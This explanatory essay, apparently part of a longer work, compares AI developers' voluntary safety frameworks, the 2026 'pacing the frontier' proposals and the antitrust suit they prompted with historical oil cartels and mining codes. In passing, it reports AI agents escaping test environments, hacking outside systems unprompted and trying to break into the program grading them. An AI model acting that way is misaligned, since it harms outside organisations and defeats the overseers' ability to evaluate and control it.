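After 1932 Texas set its production limits by market demand, as a cartel would. Limits meant only to save oil would have depended on the rock and pressure in each field, not on how much petrol people bought. *The Political Economy of Crude Oil Cartelization in the United States, 1933–1972* (Libecap 1989) describes the system as a government-sponsored cartel that fixed the price of oil sold between states for nearly forty years. The Connally Act gave consumers some protection by telling the president to suspend the ban on hot oil if supply fell short of demand, but it left the quotas to the states.

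The quota system even discouraged the better remedy, running each field as a single unit. A unit could produce more oil from the same field, but under a fixed state total, any increase in its allowance had to come out of another field's. The companies that stood to lose protested, and regulators tended to keep the increase small.

Defenders of the quotas could reply that raising the price and protecting the reservoir were hard to separate. At 4 cents a barrel nobody could afford to look after a field, and even Carl Estes, the newspaper editor who championed the small operators, came to believe that low prices were destroying them. Any agreement among rivals to produce less, including one among AI developers, is open to the same suspicion, because it can both prevent real damage and raise their profits.

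Libecap found that political pressure shifted production under the Texas quotas from low-cost producers to high-cost ones. A cartel seeking the most profit would have closed its most expensive wells first. *Political Constraints on Government Cartelization* (2001) concludes that the shift reduced the cartel's total profits. The economist Morris Adelman estimated in 1964 that the quotas added $4 billion a year to the cost of producing American oil.

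## What rules have AI developers made for themselves?

Since 2023, AI developers have made promises about precautions, such as how they will test their models and what protections they will add as the models become more dangerous, but they have no equivalent of the oil companies' quotas. They made some of these promises jointly, usually at a government's invitation, and each company wrote others for itself.

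### Promises made together

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Eight more joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies promised to test new models before release, with help from outside experts, and to publish reports on what the models could do. They also promised to guard their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. There was no penalty for breaking these promises. Like many squatters, the companies expected the law to follow, and they meant the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

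A few days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members work out shared safety practices, and in 2025 they agreed to tell one another about threats and about weaknesses in their models. The forum does not settle disputes between members or limit what they build.

The strictest joint promise is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, later twenty, signed them, including the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each company agreed to publish a framework for keeping risks below the level it considered intolerable. If it could not do so, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". No other joint promise contains a duty to stop, but each company set its own threshold for when this one applies.

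In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and they published the results in August. Each company relaxed some safeguards so that the other could test its models properly. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more likely than Claude to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more but made more mistakes. These results were useful to outsiders because each company had a motive to find its rival's faults. Neither company committed to acting on the other's findings.

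The latest joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, after several company heads had called for slower development. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently admitted that their models had got out of test environments, and in some cases into other organisations' computers.

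Under the accord, each company must monitor its models for dangerous abilities and have an internal team, then an outside auditor, check that the monitoring works. A committee of independent directors receives the reports. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which gives most of the wording, the auditor judges whether the controls are "operating as intended". Each company decides what its controls are meant to do, so an auditor could approve weak controls that worked as intended. Trump called the accord morally binding. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

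### A safety framework, clause by clause

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards it will apply as its models become more dangerous. It is the industry's closest equivalent to a mining code. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the idea, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the aim was partly to create urgency. A company that had declared it unsafe to train a model with a certain ability without certain protections would have to hurry to build them.

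Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a detailed example. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Four kinds of ability trigger extra safeguards. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and a third concerns AI systems in sensitive positions that might sabotage the people relying on them. The fourth is the ability to automate AI research, which could make every other danger arrive sooner.

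Anthropic considers the research threshold crossed if its models could replace all its researchers at no more than five times the cost, or if using AI to do AI research has probably doubled the pace of progress. For example, if companies normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, models effectively get nine times the computation. At double the pace, two years of progress would fit into one, and effective computation would grow 81 times (9 × 9) in that year.

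A July 2026 revision settled that the threshold is not crossed when AI tools only keep progress from slowing. Suppose the yearly gain would have fallen from 9 times to 3 times without AI tools, but the tools keep it at 9. The tools have doubled the pace, because a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may simply continue, whereas the policy is meant to catch the point at which AI improvement becomes self-reinforcing.

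Anthropic judges its own case. Its experts write a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether the report is adequate and whether development goes ahead. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, only if their argument depends heavily on what rivals are doing. Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer if a model has crossed the research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out too much for readers to judge it. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic. It can publish criticism but cannot stop a release, whereas Sawmill Flat's arbitrators decided who kept the claim.

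Anthropic faces few consequences if it breaks its own rules. Staff can report a breach anonymously, and the company must investigate, correct it and keep the board informed. About once a year an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. Anthropic can choose whether to tell the public about a serious breach. Claim jumpers had a strong reason to watch for miners who broke the work rule, because they could take over the claim, but nobody gets a similar reward for catching Anthropic.

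Changing the policy is easy too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. Anthropic has published nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Johnson County's claim club could change its rules only with the votes of three-fifths of those at a meeting, which it held only twice a year.

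### Promises that depend on rivals

The biggest change came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. The new version divided that commitment into goals Anthropic expects to meet by itself and recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

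Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it clearly leads the race to a model that can automate research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe, or until it loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

Suppose Anthropic and three rivals all have such models, and only two of the rivals can show strong safeguards. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and one rival is not careful. The promises also lapse when Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing, because they depend on clear or strong evidence, which Anthropic admits in the policy it will often lack. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but this is a statement of intent and does not bind it.

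Other developers have similar clauses. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly admit the adjustment, and it would still keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that this could cover even a model OpenAI rated a "critical risk". Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

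There is a reasonable defence of these clauses, which is that they turn a promise into something like a convention, and many conventions last. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave promises in place that it would not honour, but worries that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken theirs. A convention is harder to maintain among developers because they have to guess at much of what their rivals do, whereas a miner could see whether his neighbour was respecting the boundary between their claims.

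### Looser, stricter and sometimes costly

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tightened and loosened their rules since 2025.

| Date | Company | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without them | Looser |
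| May 2025 | Anthropic | Stopped requiring its third safety level to stop theft by skilled insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Made its promises to delay depend on rivals, but added regular Risk Reports | Mixed |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Let its trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Cut the guaranteed readership of the full Risk Reports from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 people | Looser |
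| August 2026 | OpenAI | Required stronger isolation and wider monitoring of models in training | Stricter |

Anthropic made its March and May 2025 changes at an awkward time, within two months of releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it launched under its third safety level. It justified them by saying that abilities don't arrive in neat levels, and that the danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model rather than from a few employees stealing one. Those reasons may well be right. But Anthropic was the only party its rule bound, whereas miners who voted to loosen a rule had to live beside the others who benefited from the change.

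In 2025 OpenAI changed how it rates the risk of its models. Under its 2023 framework it rated them after adding safeguards, whereas under the new one it rated their abilities and then judged whether the safeguards were good enough. A dangerous model with strong protections could have passed either test, so the change was smaller than Fortune made it sound when it reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously ruled out anything above medium. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the new version, makes a more telling criticism. It found the framework better organised but complained that it hardly specified how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment".

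Even so, companies have sometimes accepted delays and used extra computing power to meet their own standards. In August 2026 OpenAI found early evidence that a model called Astra might reach its "Critical" level of hacking ability. It had already halted some of its research in a separate incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also required monitoring that uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first the company had given.

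OpenAI's framework did not prevent the trouble. The company acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered all the training in which models used tools, and that it needed to go beyond the framework. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Anthropic acted on its own rules that autumn. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the company activated part of its policy in November. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). No joint agreement required the pause.

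### What outsiders found when they checked

Researchers can check what companies publish much more easily than what they do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on public evidence that they had kept the 2023 promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means the company had disclosed nothing that earned a point, which could reflect secrecy about its security as easily as neglect.

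*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after the Seoul summit, out of twenty that had promised to. It scores each framework against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries such as aviation. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so companies could have closed much of the gap to full marks by borrowing from rivals. Closing the rest would require practices that no developer had yet written down.

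A company's score on paper does not prove how careful it is. A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is more direct evidence. Google made the model public in March 2025 but did not publish its first safety report on it until some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them, and nobody had the authority to decide.

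Anthropic also publicly grades its progress on its own goals. One goal was to develop an automated method for finding "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. In October 2026 it announced that it had met this goal nearly three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have clearly missed it, unlike many company promises, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

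### Taking from one another

AI developers have far fewer rules than the miners had about taking from one another, even though much of what they own is easy to copy. A company can send a rival's model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. This gives its model some of the rival model's abilities without the company paying the full cost of developing them.

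The leading American developers forbid this in their terms of service, and they enforce the ban mainly by cutting off access. In August 2025 Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI's technical staff had broken the terms by using Anthropic's coding tools. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems was standard practice. Despite the dispute, Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing, and the two companies published their joint tests the same month.

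Cutting off access works less well against a company that hides who it is, because it can replace a blocked account at almost no cost. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The rules against distillation also protect only the developers, not the people whose work they use. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites.

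Developers have made no rule against hiring one another's staff, and an agreement not to would probably be illegal. In 2010 the US Department of Justice forced several technology companies, including Apple and Google, to abandon promises not to recruit from each other. California also refuses to enforce most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. A researcher can therefore take years of experience to a competitor, but not their employer's files. xAI sued OpenAI in 2025, accusing it of hiring xAI's employees to obtain trade secrets.

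Amodei (2026) thinks competition for staff can help enforce good behaviour. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This resembles the boycotts that protected claims in Brazil. It is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and he gives no figures, but it would explain why companies copy some practices that no rule requires.

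AI developers can also take credit for one another's discoveries. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported that month, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denied having seen the work and said that what Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

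A mining camp would have sent this dispute to a jury of men with no stake in the ground. Mathematicians have journals and long-standing customs for deciding who came first, but these were not designed for cases in which one side uses tools the other owns. Buckmaster could not inspect OpenAI's records, and the developers had not agreed on an arbitrator who could.

### Which promises became law

California was the first American state to make safety frameworks a legal duty. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, and cannot punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. If a company changes its framework significantly, it has 30 days to publish the new version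 and its reasons. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The law largely lets companies decide what their rules say, much as California's courts had let the miners decide. This encourages vague rules, because a company that commits to less is less likely to break its commitments. The $1 million penalty is also small. According to Basu, OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion from investors in September 2026, and the penalty is about 0.003 per cent of that.

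In an early complaint under the law, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required for systems with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work by themselves for long periods.

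The European Union's AI Act goes further, obliging developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how they can show that they have done so. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must still obey the act. The code builds on the companies' frameworks but specifies much more of what a framework must contain. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. From August 2026 the European Commission could fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more.

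Companies have responded by keeping their legal and voluntary promises in separate documents. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it met the Californian and European rules, and said that its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53 outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Separating the promises lets companies commit to more than the law requires without risking a fine, but a regulator may have no power over some of the strictest promises.

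The federal government has relied on cooperation. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials had finished the framework by August but would not say what it contained. According to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), only companies that might choose to take part would see the details. By contrast, anyone could look at Johnson County's claim book for 12½ cents.

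Anthropic wants the government to go much further. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says the company supported SB 53 and similar bills in New York and Illinois, but argues that transparency is no longer enough. He proposes regulating AI models like aircraft, with mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and a federal power to block dangerous models. Like the big oil companies that asked for state quotas, Anthropic could be right about the danger and still gain if its rivals had to pay costs it already pays.

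## Can rival AI developers agree to slow down?

Anthropic paused its releases on its own at the end of November 2026. But when one careful company slows down alone, the main effect is to change who is in front. In September, the heads of four leading developers, including Anthropic, had said that the whole field should slow down. By early December they had not settled by how much, and some of their customers were suing them for having agreed on this.

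### Nine hours in September

In June the Anthropic Institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and build its own successor without human help. In it, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same in a way it could check. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown by a certain date.

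Dario Amodei took up the phrase on Saturday 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for having changed his mind about slowing down, which he thought had made little sense in 2023. One was that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer because AI was doing more of the work of building AI. The other was the incident involving Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over much of the internet.

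He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and that outsiders should confirm they had done so, not that companies should stop. He proposed that every frontier developer let independent evaluators work inside the company, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers could now study misbehaviour in real systems instead of guessing at it.

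Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, describes how rival developers' leaders responded to the essay on the day it appeared. It was published at 10 a.m. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI was formerly xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. At 12.30 p.m. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

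The companies had reasons to speak up that weekend besides the essay. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning about the technology, members of Congress wanted to act before the November elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

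### What each company promised

Most of what the four men wrote was agreement with an opinion. Only two of them attached a commitment to it.

| Company | What it committed to in September | What it only endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Giving outside evaluators employee-like access, starting at once | Common standards and limits on pace, with government help |
| OpenAI | Giving outside evaluators the same access, and starting work without waiting for a law | Pacing the frontier, and a federal framework of safety rules |
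| Google DeepMind | No specific step | The direction of Amodei's essay |
| SpaceXAI | No specific step | Amodei's essay, in three words |

Embedded evaluators would work more like bank examiners than auditors who visit once a year. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes them as having offices, access badges and company laptops. They would report incidents, examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished product, and check whether it kept its own safety commitments. Amodei called this the key step for verification, since no company will slow down for long if it has to take its rivals' word that they are slowing too. But evaluators can only verify a limit that has been set, and nobody named a rate, a starting date or a kind of training that had to wait.

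The White House accord of 29 September did not supply one either. The signed text, which Trump posted on his social network, is two pages long, and one of those pages is signatures. By Mascellino's account, all four layers of control concern whether a company's safeguards work, and none limits how fast it builds. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei later described the accord as advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators, which is generous, because an outside auditor who assesses a company's controls need not work in its offices or see its training runs.

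### Why slowing down together may be illegal

Amodei acknowledged in the essay that some kinds of coordination were legally difficult. He wanted the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

The obstacle is section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, which forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. It applies only to agreements, so a company that decides on its own to slow down does not violate it. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement are illegal "per se", meaning that courts accept no justification for them. Price fixing is one, and agreeing to limit output is usually another.

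*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), published before the September events, explains why a joint pause fits the second description uncomfortably well. Companies that compete for the same customers would be promising one another to hold back new products for a time. The article works through a scheme, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If one company's model turns out to be good at designing pathogens, for example, that company stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models. Everyone looks for a fix, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

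How risky this is depends on who has bound whom.

| Version of the scheme | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses | More defensible than a joint agreement, but one company's failure still holds back another's output |
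| The companies agree with one another to pause | High, possibly illegal per se |
| A statute requires developers to stop at set thresholds | Largely gone, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

For companies to rely on a pause, it would need a firm commitment, a duty to notify, some means of checking and a penalty for cheating. But all of these would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A pause without them would be safer in court but less likely to hold, because no company could be confident that the others would follow.

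Safety may be a weak defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would cause shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be kinder to AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who had no part in hiring the engineer. The scale of the harm is a better argument, but the companies that want to coordinate would be asking judges to take their word for it.

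Felstead doesn't want a general exemption for AI companies. A statute would be the cleanest remedy, but Felstead considers it the least likely in the near term. A more modest remedy would be new guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened a joint inquiry into their existing guidance on collaboration between competitors. The new guidance could explain when a court should weigh up a safety pause instead of condemning it outright. State attorneys general and customers could still sue, whatever the federal agencies decide.

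### Buist v. Anthropic

Within a week, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in the federal court for northern California on 18 September. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country, and are asking for an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss). They argue that subscribers pay for a product that keeps improving, so an agreement to improve it more slowly than competition would have makes the subscription worth less.

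The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They allege that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with the essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. Amodei had asked for an antitrust waiver, but none exists. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an antitrust exemption or a law. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that cooperation between OpenAI and two of its rivals, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had begun several weeks earlier. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs take Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew the law was a problem, and Altman's reply as proof that they went ahead regardless.

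The posts of 12 September look like weak evidence of a conspiracy. An agreement can be unwritten, but the parties must commit to something, and it is hard to say what Musk committed to by posting "Dario is right". Executives are also free to hold the same opinion and to ask the government for the same law. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption.

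Lehane's statement could matter more, because it concerns what the companies did rather than what they thought. If they spent those weeks on testing methods and attacks on their models, that is the kind of cooperation the Frontier Model Forum was set up for. If they also discussed when to train or release models, the plaintiffs would have something much closer to an output agreement. The public statements don't settle what the work covered, and the plaintiffs would need to get past a motion to dismiss before they could demand internal records that might settle it.

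Subscribers would also have to show that they lost something. This puts the companies in an odd position, because their best evidence that subscribers lost nothing is that development did not slow down.

No ruling had been reported by early December, less than three months after the filing. The suit may affect behaviour long before a court decides it. Felstead argues that a company's lawyers consider whether they want to spend years defending a safety agreement in court, rather than whether it would eventually survive. The six oil companies on the Yates field had a similar fear in 1928, and asked Texas to enforce their agreement.

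### A ruse, a psyop or a conflict of interest

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, did not believe the companies needed government help. Late on 12 September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without it. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or "an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture is when companies use the rules meant to control them to their own advantage, typically by burdening smaller competitors. Sacks repeated the charge against Amodei's November proposals, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

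The challenge is a fair test of sincerity, and Anthropic has met part of it by letting in evaluators and pausing releases. It is a lopsided test of whether slowing down is possible, because any company can slow down alone if it accepts falling behind, but the companies cannot all promise one another to do so without inviting a lawsuit like the one they got. Sacks was also satisfied by much less at the end of the month, when he welcomed the White House accord as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, although nothing in it required them to slow down.

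Whether a rule amounts to capture depends on whom it burdens. Compulsory audits and risk reports cost small developers proportionally more than large ones, so incumbents might well favour them. A limit on how quickly the strongest models can help build their successors would first restrict the companies that have those models, so it would be an unusual request from a would-be monopolist. It could still benefit the leading company if it kept the companies in their current ranking.

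Antitrust advocates are suspicious for a different reason. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse, but they propose a way for rivals to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Their position is fairly close to that of Felstead, who also wants the permission to be narrow, with conditions that prevent companies from using it to hide ordinary collusion. Altman also said the work could begin without an exemption. The main disagreement is over limits on pace, where the legal risk is greatest.

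Others think the industry should not police itself at all. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, argues that AI could "spin out of human control" if private agreements between profit-making companies decide what counts as safe. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and calls the present race a recipe for the worst outcomes. But Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares, and doubts that a company in that position can be trusted to set the terms.

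In a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf notes that Amodei was very worried but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Altman had put off OpenAI's, saying the company had too much safety work to do. Anthropic's sale went ahead on 19 November and was the largest on record, according to the Associated Press. Basu reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while laying out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

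Karpf's best objection is to the comparison with banking. Supervisors who work inside a bank are effective because the government can punish the bank. An evaluator invited in by Anthropic can write a critical report, but Anthropic decides what to do about it. Amodei would presumably reply that he wants the law to require evaluators everywhere, and that starting voluntarily shows it can be done. That answers the charge of hypocrisy better than the charge of weakness, because until such a law exists, publicity is the evaluators' only leverage.

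### How much time a lead can buy

Even a perfectly enforced American agreement would leave out Chinese developers. Berkowitz noted that nobody in China seemed to be having a similar change of heart. Amodei accepted this limit, writing that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones.

If American developers slow down alone, the extra time they gain before Chinese developers catch up equals the lead they started with, however gently they slow down. Suppose they are eight months ahead and drop to half speed while Chinese developers carry on as before. After 16 months, the Americans have made eight months' worth of progress and the Chinese 16, so they are level, and the Americans have gained eight months for safety work. If the Americans drop only to three-quarters speed, the lead lasts 32 months, in which they make 24 months' worth of progress, so they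 again gain eight months. To get the year or two that Amodei hoped for, they would need a lead that long, or Chinese developers would have to slow down as well.

This assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. If Anthropic is right that Chinese companies have trained on millions of Claude's answers, slower American progress would also slow those companies, and the time gained would be longer. Keeping the American restrictions on exporting advanced chips, as Amodei wants, would also lengthen it. But a Chinese developer that sees the leaders slowing has more to gain by hurrying.

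Amodei ranked possible agreements between rival governments by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still. Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent. The comparison helps explain why rivals might agree to a limit, but it is less useful for understanding how they would check compliance. Satellites can photograph missile silos, whereas a training run inside a data centre looks much like any other heavy computing.

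Diplomacy between the United States and China has so far reached about the lowest level of cooperation on AI, and none of it addresses the pace of development. In September the two countries announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and the Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement after the talks included that agreement.

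### The November proposal

By November Amodei had moved from asking for talks to outlining a law. His second essay has five parts, covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and a way of pacing the frontier as a whole. Under his outline, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei still called a full stop infeasible and undesirable.

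Suppose, for simplicity, that a fixed wait is added to the time it takes to build each generation of models. The wait hardly matters while building takes a long time, but it matters a great deal if AI makes building quick.

| Time to build one generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 generations a year | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 generations a year | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

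With a 90-day wait, building models four times as fast would less than double the number of generations a year. That is roughly what a speed limit on recursive self-improvement ought to do, though a company might get round the wait by improving its models more in each generation, or by arguing that its new model was not "much stronger".

The 14-day column reflects a wait already in force inside Anthropic, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. The company imposed this real restriction on itself, but it is much weaker than the one it wants the law to impose on everybody. Competition explains the gap well enough, because Anthropic would bear the whole burden of a 90-day wait if it adopted one alone.

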